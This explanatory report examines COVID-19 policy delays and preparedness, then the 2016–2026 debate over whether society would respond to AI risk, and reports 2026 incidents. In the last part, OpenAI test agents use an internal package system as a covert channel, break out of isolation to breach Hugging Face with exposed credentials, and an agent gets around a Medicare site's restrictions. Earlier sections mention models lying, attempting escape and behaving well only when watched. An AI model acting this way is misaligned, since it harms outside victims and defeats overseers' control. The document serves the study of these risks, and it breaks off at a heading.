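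By 5 January 2020, Taiwan was testing feverish travellers from Wuhan for 26 known viruses, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. Taiwan's command centre coordinated more than 100 measures in 50 days. *The Use of Digital Tools to Mitigate the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that Taiwan had only seven deaths by 6 September 2020 and no national lockdown. Most of Taiwan's COVID-19 deaths came in 2022, after vaccines had become widely available.

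Accounts of Taiwan's success often emphasise the border, but its bigger advantage was probably that officials traced the contacts of each case and monitored those in quarantine. *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* calculates that Taiwan introduced a border closure one day after China's first reported case, against an average of about 50 days in 49 other places. However, the measure it counts as a closure, taken on 31 December, was a health check for passengers. Taiwan barred foreign travellers from the whole of mainland China slightly later than the United States did, and Italy stopped flights from China a week earlier still.

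Taiwan had built much of this system after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related virus. *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation* notes that Taiwan's airports had screened passengers for fever since 2004. This fits Weber's view that experience teaches better than description, but experience alone was not enough. SARS also killed 44 people in Canada, yet in 2019 the country closed an emergency warehouse and threw away some 2 million expired masks. Written plans were also a poor guide to how well a country would cope. An international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries for an epidemic.

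The public inquiry into Britain's response concluded in November 2025 that the government had done "too little, too late". Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, called February 2020 a "lost month" (RNZ, 2025). She found that all four of the United Kingdom's governments knew that month how bad a reasonable worst case could be, according to KION.

### What two weeks' delay costs

Suppose a country has 1,000 new infections a day and the number doubles every three days, as American case counts did in March 2020. The government can impose restrictions that make new infections halve every 12 days. If it acts today, about 18,000 more people will catch the virus. If 1 per cent of them die, that is 180 deaths.

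If it waits two weeks, new infections grow by a factor of 2^(14/3), or about 25, to some 25,000 a day. Roughly 94,000 people catch the virus during the wait and another 452,000 while infections decline. The total is about 546,000 infections and 5,500 deaths, around 30 times as many as without the wait.

The delay also makes the restrictions last longer. With infections halving every 12 days, it takes another 56 days to return to 1,000 a day, so a government that delays restrictions to spare businesses may have to close them for eight weeks longer. The added time depends heavily on how fast the virus is spreading.

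| Doubling time | Growth during one week's delay | Growth during two weeks' delay | Extra restrictions after two weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times | 56 days |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 34 days |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times | 24 days |

Waiting for visible harm is especially dangerous with COVID-19, because people who die of it typically caught it about three weeks earlier. If new infections double every three days, they grow 128-fold in that time. One death in a day would then suggest about 100 new infections a day three weeks earlier and 12,800 a day now.

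The example leaves out immunity, crowded hospitals and people's own caution. The British inquiry's estimate suggests that caution mattered a great deal. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the inquiry's finding that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48 per cent of the total. On this estimate, the week's delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9 (1 ÷ 0.52), whereas doubling every three days would have multiplied them by five. Growth had probably slowed because many people were already staying at home after the government's advice of 16 March. The inquiry thought that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Nobody can check such a claim, since it comes from modelling what would have happened under different policies.

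### Governments copied one another

In March 2020 most rich countries closed schools, banned gatherings and restricted movement within about two weeks of each other, although their outbreaks, populations and hospitals differed widely. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) studied the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and found that other countries' actions strongly influenced each government's decision. Strong democracies were slower to act but copied others more.

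In this account, governments behave rather like Granovetter's rioters. The first leader to close schools has to justify the decision alone, but later ones can point to the countries that have already done it. Copying can also be sensible, because a government with little evidence of its own can learn from countries that have thought about the problem. But some of the apparent copying may have been a common reaction to the same news, such as Italy's hospitals filling up and the WHO declaring a pandemic on 11 March 2020. These explanations are difficult to separate statistically because so much happened within a fortnight.

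If imitation was as strong as Sebhatu and colleagues believe, when the whole group responded depended on a few early movers. Imitation also meant that countries took the same step at very different stages of their epidemics. On 10 March, Greece decided to close its schools, when it had fewer than 100 confirmed cases. Britain closed its schools on 20 March, when it had almost 4,000. Copying helped Greece act early in its epidemic, but Britain acted late even though it moved only ten days after Greece.

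Governments were less willing to copy each other in relaxing COVID-19 restrictions than in tightening them. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) followed restrictions across the OECD from January 2020 to March 2022, and PoliSciData titled its summary of the work *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*. One plausible reason is that a leader who keeps a needless restriction makes many people slightly worse off, whereas one who lifts it too early may be blamed for deaths.

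### People stayed at home before they had to

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, the economists Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) asked how much of the fall in American economic activity resulted from government orders. They used mobile phone records to count visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. They compared businesses in the same local economy that faced different rules because they were on opposite sides of a state or county border. Illinois, for example, ordered people to stay at home, but neighbouring Iowa never did.

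Goolsbee and Syverson found that customer visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and that stay-at-home orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect, and fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, which suggests they feared infection, since the orders gave them no reason to prefer a quiet shop. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only slightly.

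The comparison probably understates what governments achieved. If an order in Illinois frightened people in Iowa, people on both sides of the border would change their behaviour, and the comparison would miss that effect. It also misses the effects of the national emergency and the constant official advice, because these reached everyone. Even so, these omissions seem unlikely to be large enough to raise the 7 points to most of the 60.

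This is good evidence for people who warn of sleepwalk bias. Tens of millions of Americans gave up ordinary activities without waiting for the law to require it. But they responded to deaths nearby, which resulted from infections weeks earlier. Syverson also explained why voluntary caution is not enough in an article by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. People take precautions until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, and they do not fully consider the people they might infect. There is therefore a case for restrictions even when most of the public is already careful.

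### Polarisation and fatigue

Americans soon divided over how serious the virus was. By July 2020, 85 per cent of Democrats but 46 per cent of Republicans told Pew that it was a major threat to the population's health. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz later compared death records with voter registrations in Florida and Ohio. Once all adults could get a vaccine in 2021, the excess death rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The records did not include vaccination status, but the gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates.

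In Canada, politicians of all the main parties took the virus seriously in the spring of 2020, and Eric Merkley and colleagues found no comparable split among their voters. Whether people divide by party may depend more on what party leaders say early on than on the danger itself. If so, polls taken before a crisis will be a poor guide to who will support the response.

People also tired of some precautions, though less than officials had feared. Anna Petherick and colleagues analysed surveys from 14 countries and found that people gradually kept less distance from others during 2020, while mask wearing increased. Distancing is harder to sustain because it deprives people of company every day, whereas wearing a mask becomes a habit. In March 2020 some British officials had argued against acting too early because they expected the public not to tolerate restrictions for long. The decline in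 distancing was small, however, and a government that delays to avoid fatigue will need stricter measures for longer, which tire people most.

### Limits on emergency powers

Governments had used powers that few people had thought about before, and courts and legislatures began to remove some of them. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020. That November, the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services. It ended a national ban on evictions in August 2021, and in January 2022 it blocked a rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or take regular tests. Spain's constitutional court ruled in July 2021 that the government had used the wrong legal procedure for its first lockdown.

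By September 2021, more than half of US states had passed laws that weakened public health powers. Some of these laws prevented local officials from closing businesses or requiring masks. Pennsylvania's voters changed their constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. That limit covers every kind of disaster, so it would also apply to an emergency caused by AI.

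There are good arguments for such limits. An official who can close churches and businesses indefinitely has a great deal of power, and a legislature should have some say after the first weeks. A 21-day limit still lets a governor act at once. Laws that forbid a particular measure are much riskier, because legislators wrote them with COVID-19 in mind. A future virus might kill far more children, and officials in some states would have to change the law before they could use a banned measure.

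### Preparedness budgets after the pandemic

Congress approved about 4.6 trillion dollars to deal with COVID-19 and its economic effects, including cheques to most households. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending 65 billion dollars, about 1.4 per cent of the amount approved for COVID-19, over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and early warning for the next pandemic. Congress did not fund the plan. In December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but provided no comparable budget.

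The economic case for the plan was strong. The International Monetary Fund estimated in early 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy 13.8 trillion dollars by the end of 2024. Even without counting lives saved, spending 65 billion dollars would be worthwhile for the world if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about half a percentage point (65 billion ÷ 13.8 trillion ≈ 0.5 per cent). For the spending to be worthwhile for the United States alone, the reduction would have to be larger, since other countries would receive much of the benefit.

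The voter behavior that Healy and Malhotra found would explain why Congress preferred relief, but not why spending against terrorism kept rising for years after the 2001 attacks while spending on pandemic preparedness did not keep rising after COVID-19. People may have wanted to forget the pandemic after living through lockdowns, which the terrorist attacks had not caused. Preparedness had also become a partisan issue. In 2025 the Trump administration left the new White House pandemic office largely without staff and cancelled about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology used in two of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

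International funding followed a similar course. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed another 10.5 billion dollars a year in outside funding to prepare for pandemics. A new fund at the World Bank started with about 2 billion dollars in total. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement but left the rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later negotiation. At the same meeting they approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 that was 21 per cent smaller than planned, largely because the United States, once the organisation's largest donor, was leaving. The US withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

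## Whether society would respond to AI danger: the argument, 2016–2026

Governments spent trillions on COVID-19 once it was killing people, but very little on preparing for the next pandemic. People who worry about advanced AI have argued since before the pandemic about whether society would treat AI the same way. Much of the argument is about whether anyone would act before a disaster, because some of them expect that an AI disaster large enough to convince everyone would be too large to recover from.

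### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016, the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters are often too gloomy because they leave out people's efforts to prevent a disaster, an error he called sleepwalk bias. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a bloody revolution, and later forecasters expected the world to run short of resources or its computers to fail in January 2000. Schubert thought most of these disasters could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent them.

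Schubert suggested two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and forecasters often confuse warnings with predictions. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, while a prediction has to include the chance that somebody will. Suppose the chance of disaster is 60 per cent if governments ignore a danger and 10 per cent if they act, and the chance that they act is 75 per cent. The warning is then 60 per cent, but the prediction is 22.5 per cent (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10).

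Readers replied by citing disasters that people foresaw but failed to stop, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. They also questioned some of the popular success stories. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war partly because the Soviet Union fell apart, which surprised almost everyone, so it is a poor example of foresight. Other predicted disasters may never have been likely. Measuring the bias would require a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody has collected.

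Schubert accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster and presented the bias as one reason for optimism, which other considerations might outweigh. Schubert later added to the essay that sleepwalking is more likely when people cannot observe a danger in time or cannot do much about it. This qualification makes the argument more plausible in general but less reassuring about AI, because an AI system that conceals its plans is hard to observe in time. Optimism can also be self-defeating if it leads people to assume that others will deal with the problem.

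### Would anyone hear an alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2017 that no event would serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. When a fire alarm sounds, people know that everyone else also knows there may be a fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when they were with two people working for the researchers who ignored it.

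Others expected many warnings. A contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, an online discussion from 2020, predicted that AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert. The contributor expected these failures to show most people there was a serious problem, but also thought it plausible that people would heed them no better than they had warnings of a pandemic.

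People disagree partly because they define "warning shot" very differently. One person at MIRI counted only sudden events at least a tenth as shocking and deadly as the attacks of September 2001, and put the chance of one ever happening at about 12 per cent. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* requires an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The writer Gwern objects that such definitions are circular, because they count whatever turns out to convince people as a warning shot. Anyone unconvinced can always describe the same event as a minor fault that engineers have already fixed.

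Even careful people can agree on how much an incident proves and still disagree about whether it is an emergency. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study from the psychologist Philip Tetlock that shows how. The study brought together participants who disagreed about AI and looked for evidence that would change their minds. The most important evidence was whether an evaluation group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. That multiplies the odds by about ten but still leaves them 99 per cent confident that there will be no catastrophe. Evidence of the same strength would move someone who began at 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

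### Carlsmith on correction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the most detailed attempts to work out what would happen after an AI system began seeking power against its developers' wishes. In a report on existential risk from AI, published in its final form in 2022, he expected weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways that people could detect and stop. These warning shots would be better if they came early, because researchers would have more time to learn from them.

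Carlsmith also expected serious failures to set off what the report calls corrective feedback loops. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and a frightening enough failure could lead to large-scale bans that would otherwise be unthinkable. People have held back from profitable or powerful technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power, for example, and ethical objections stopped human cloning.

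But Carlsmith thought it overoptimistic to rely on this, for three reasons. First, noticing a problem does not solve it, and a quick fix may hide it. If developers punish a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings could become rarer without the systems becoming safer. Third, some developers may carry on because they consider the risk smaller than others do, or because they want the profits, which would put pressure on more cautious developers to do the same.

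Carlsmith compared this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments began discussing it at a high level in the late 1960s, but emissions were still too high half a century later. Carlsmith says the comparison is imperfect because the harm from an AI system could be much more immediate and easier to trace.

In the original 2021 version of the report, Carlsmith gave a 40 per cent chance that misaligned AI systems would permanently disempower humanity if they had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. This is a personal guess, but it shows that someone can take AI takeover seriously and still think society would probably correct even a very large failure.

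### COVID-19 as a practice run

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought the pandemic had already shown how governments would respond to AI danger. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to work on biological risks first, as practice. One aim was to stop gain-of-function research, which makes viruses deadlier or more infectious to study them. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares reported that campaigners had achieved approximately nothing.

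Soares thought banning dangerous virus research should have been easier than controlling AI. The research employs few people and makes little money, and the world had just lived through a pandemic. AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to resist controls, and the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not deal with virus research after COVID-19, they seemed unlikely to deal with AI after a smaller shock.

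Critics replied that Soares was relying on a single example. Governments had acted forcefully after the September 2001 attacks, prepared for the year 2000 problem, tracked asteroids and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The critics added that a government can handle one task well and still fail at an easier one. A commenter in Britain, who had found it fairly easy to influence pandemic policy there, asked what the failed American campaigns had tried. Defenders of Soares answered that AI would require governments to do better than they had in any of these cases.

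The pandemic is also an imperfect test because nobody has established whether it began in a laboratory. A ban on risky virus research would therefore have been a precaution, unlike repairing a faulty reactor, which addresses a known cause. There was still some response, though it was late and incomplete. By 2025 the US government was moving to stop funding gain-of-function research, but other countries had not followed.

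### ChatGPT and the policies of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone could find out what it could do by typing in a question, without needing an expert to explain it. Over the following year, the risk of human extinction from AI became a mainstream subject without a disaster to prompt it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan doubted that the risk deserved such attention, but noted that both Downing Street and the White House had mentioned it.

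| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of others sign a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| July 2023 | In a poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agree with that statement |
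| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, sign a declaration |

In the essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, took these events as evidence against "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Many stories about AI risk had assumed that society would hardly react. In one from 2022, an AI-designed virus kills about 1,000 people and a model tries to escape from its data centre, but the public forgets each incident as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, whereas harm from a new and rapidly improving technology would make them fear worse to come.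 Slovic and colleagues called a similar idea signal value.

Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI affected more of people's lives, because AI would improve visibly over years, governments would often listen to experts, and almost everyone would care about not being killed. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Barnett's bigger worry was that legislators would act hastily and get the details wrong, so Barnett thought campaigners should spend less effort on raising alarm and more on improving the rules.

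Several readers thought Barnett had misread the cause of the 2023 policies. One replied that they "did not 'just happen'", because people worried about AI had worked hard for them. If so, campaigning worked, which is a reason to do more of it. Another reader pointed out that China had regulated recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act, without much concern about extinction. That supports Barnett's claim that governments will regulate AI anyway, but not the claim that they will regulate its most extreme risks.

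Others thought it was too early to celebrate. The Bletchley declaration was vague and barely mentioned control of AI systems. One participant reported that the summit had hardly discussed agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, probably because they still worked badly. Agents later caused the incidents of 2026. The reader who had accused Barnett of assuming success too soon also warned that the trend might reverse.

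President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a stalled AI bill in Britain and an EU that has delayed and slimmed down its AI Act, even though the public remained concerned. California, however, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Barnett's forecast runs until 2035 and could still come true, but the reversals suggest that rules do not tighten steadily as AI becomes more important, and that a policy made by executive order can be revoked in a day.

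### Growing used to the signs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task), Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on warning shots. In one of the book's online supplements, *Will there be warning shots?*, they point out that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI system lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in experiments, and humanity has barely reacted.

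They think this happened because each sign was easy to dismiss. The models tried to escape only occasionally, in artificial tests, and may have been playing a role. Danger also may not grow in proportion to ability, so in their example an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

*The Lemoine Effect* describes how people become used to warning signs. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the critics were probably right about LaMDA, but that the episode made it harder to ask whether later systems are sentient. They expect the most easily alarmed person to raise every alarm about AI too early, and others to correctly dismiss it and then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. Gwern saw the same pattern in 2023, when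 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users and became a joke because it could not carry out its threats.

The response to ozone depletion is a counterexample to the Lemoine effect. Concern about CFCs faded in the early 1980s but revived after scientists discovered the ozone hole. People can take a dismissed alarm seriously again if the new evidence is clearly different from the old. The Lemoine effect is more likely when each sign is only slightly worse than the last.

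People might draw the wrong lesson even from a real disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attack that people could survive, so any survivable disaster will involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Investigators might also be unable to prove that AI had helped. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq after September 2001 as an example of officials using a shock to do something they already wanted to do. A warning can also speed up a race. Within two years of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the US government had tripled the budget of its National Science Foundation.

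Each group may also expect another to act. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* reports that policymakers in Washington often tell its authors that the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will solve the problem. The head of Google has said that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", but that humanity becomes more likely to rally as the risk rises. Schubert makes the same argument, but here it comes from someone who is building the technology, and it resembles the smoke-filled room in which everyone waits for someone else to act.

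Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than their evidence justifies. The warning signs that people dismissed had hurt few people or none, so we can infer little from that reaction about how people would respond to deaths or large losses. COVID-19 and Iraq are also hand-picked examples. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were already prepared to use the disaster for that purpose, so they want campaigning to start at once.

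Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a similar argument in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore thinks people will recognise such an event as a warning only if somebody has taught them beforehand what it would mean. This fits Birkland's finding that disasters change policy more when organised experts are ready.

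One reader of Elmore's essay thought small accidents would be useful even if the public didn't notice them, because engineers could study them in detail, as investigators do with air accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would work with current AI. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. AI developers, by contrast, usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

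### AI as a normal technology

All these writers assume that a strong response to the risk of AI takeover would be good. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and that a large mobilisation against superintelligence could make society less safe.

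They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that researchers may learn that its true probability is zero. The risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 was speculative in this sense, but the risk of nuclear war is not. They expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

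Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument depends only partly on the risk being small. To contain a superintelligence, a government might license a few developers and forbid them to publish their models. Many products would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models, and a few companies or officials would hold a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They recommend early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistle-blowers, which would help whether the risk is large or small.

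They expect ordinary pressures to correct most accidents. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence after poor safety results and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. With social media, however, researchers could not agree whether it had caused the harms people blamed on it, and regulators were slow to act. These cases suggest that society will respond well to AI accidents with a clear cause and badly to gradual or disputed harms.

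Some people go further and expect the public to overreact. A reader of Elmore's essay put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at 1 in 10 million, and pointed out that people object much more to deaths caused by self-driving cars than to those caused by human drivers. If those objections delay a safer technology, they cause deaths, as the fear of flying probably did after September 2001.

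The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is their confidence in testing. A system that behaves well on small tasks because it detects that it is being monitored would pass every stage of testing. They regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. This may work, but only if detection improves at least as fast as concealment. They also leave out military AI, although the American armed forces' Maven system alone has an estimated 80,000 users. Governments at war may not wait until a system has proved reliable on minor tasks.

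### Are past disasters the wrong comparison?

In August 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger challenged an assumption that optimists and pessimists often share, that governments will wait for an AI version of Chernobyl before they act. *Warning Shots: A Theory* argues that people who expect this are basing their prediction on the wrong past cases. Politicians could usually wait safely for a reactor accident or a terrorist attack because it was unlikely to kill them. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, and nobody can be sure that a smaller one would come first. Krueger expects leaders to treat AI like a possible war with a rival power once they understand this.

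Krueger prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons, because governments grasped their importance before anyone had detonated one. In Krueger's view, the public and politicians have not acted on AI mainly because they are not paying attention or do not understand the situation. Statements by experts, incidents that do little damage and even job losses could change that. Krueger also reported that concern had grown very quickly since the start of 2026.

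The nuclear comparison supports only half of the argument. Governments understood the bomb early, but they responded by building thousands of their own. A leader who sees AI as a possible war may want to win it. Many politicians were old enough to be at high risk from COVID-19, yet most Western governments still acted late. People with the most to lose may also be the slowest to believe a warning, if Mack and Baker were right about air-raid sirens.

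A reader replied that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional, and change when something visceral happens rather than when someone explains where their interests lie. Weber's card experiment gives this some support, since people who learn from experience react differently from those who read a description. The reader thought fiction might also be enough, such as a film or a detailed scenario like *AI 2027*, which describes how AI could escape control. ChatGPT is probably the best evidence for this middle position, because using it themselves frightened some people without harming them.

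### Changing minds in an hour

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

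About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Calculated from the midpoints of these ranges, the median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. The median exaggerates the change because it could only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

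| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their views most, which suggests that arguments alone can change the minds of people who have not heard them before. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, too few to show that experts became less worried. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

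The audience was unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title is a warning that everyone will die, and their initial median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. In a 2024 survey, only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Half of the audience did not complete both surveys. If none of them changed their minds, the average change across the whole audience was about 3 points. The study had no comparison group or later survey, and the speaker was one of its authors.

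Respondents were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In Schubert's terms, the question measured how seriously they took a warning, but not whether they expected society to act on it. Someone could answer 70 per cent and still think a disaster unlikely because they expected governments to step in. Respondents were not asked whether they planned to write to a politician or change their vote, so the survey is evidence of concern but not of mobilisation.

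### What each position predicts

| Position | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert (2016) | People do more to avert disaster than most forecasters expect | People repeatedly do less than forecasters expected |
| Carlsmith (2022) | Visible failures lead to recalls, rules and perhaps bans, but competition and concealment may defeat them | Serious, visible failures bring no correction at all |
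| Barnett (2023) | Rules become stricter as AI affects more of life | AI becomes far more important while rules stay weak |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | People ignore warnings or respond to the wrong danger unless campaigners have prepared them | A minor incident leads to limits on superintelligence with little preparation |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Companies and regulators correct most failures sector by sector, and central control adds new risks | A system passes its early tests and then causes harm that ordinary defences cannot contain |
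| Krueger (2026) | Leaders act before a disaster once they understand that AI threatens them | Leaders accept the danger but still do not act |

Small incidents will not easily settle the argument. If the public ignores one, Yudkowsky and Soares can say they expected it, but Barnett can say that AI did not yet matter enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor can say that the incident did not deserve more attention. New laws passed after years of campaigning would be just as ambiguous, because nobody could tell how much governments would have done without the campaigning. The content of the laws would be more informative. A duty to report incidents is compatible with almost every position, but a limit on how capable AI systems may become would be hard to explain unless governments had begun to take loss of control seriously.

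## AI incidents in 2026 and the public and government response

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers. By September, politicians in several countries were arguing about whether AI could wipe out humanity. The year's breaches killed nobody and did little known damage, so the reaction to them is a poor guide to how people would respond to a disaster, but much better evidence of how they respond to a warning shot.

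### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had weakened their usual safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents used an internal system for managing software packages as a message board to share technical information and coordinate without human direction. Once they reached the internet, they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the systems that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

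Hugging Face announced within days that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Attribution took little more than a week, but only because OpenAI recognised that its own models had carried out the attack and admitted it.

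On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it called the breach a "warning shot". It promised stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments, tighter access controls and better monitoring. It also considered why the models behaved as they did, including the effect of giving them very hard tasks with no safe way to give up.

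### The breach at Medicare

The Australian breach happened earlier but became known much later. During another internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked an agent about public spending on medicines. The agent went to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the site refused some of the agent's requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent got around the restrictions, read non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. The site held aggregate statistics, and the government does not think the agent reached anyone's medical records.

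| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI notices | 19 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns the cause | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days after it happened. It did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, and spent the other 30 "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public mailbox. The agency that received the email took another five days to alert Australia's signals intelligence service.

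Australia's own systems had missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why. Australian officials had no working equivalent of the radiation detector at Goiânia, so they had to rely on the company whose agent had broken in.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching for misbehaviour by its models, three weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. By late September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems. Some of these cases probably came to light because companies were looking harder, so the number of disclosures is weak evidence that such behaviour was becoming more common.

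### Warnings from inside the companies

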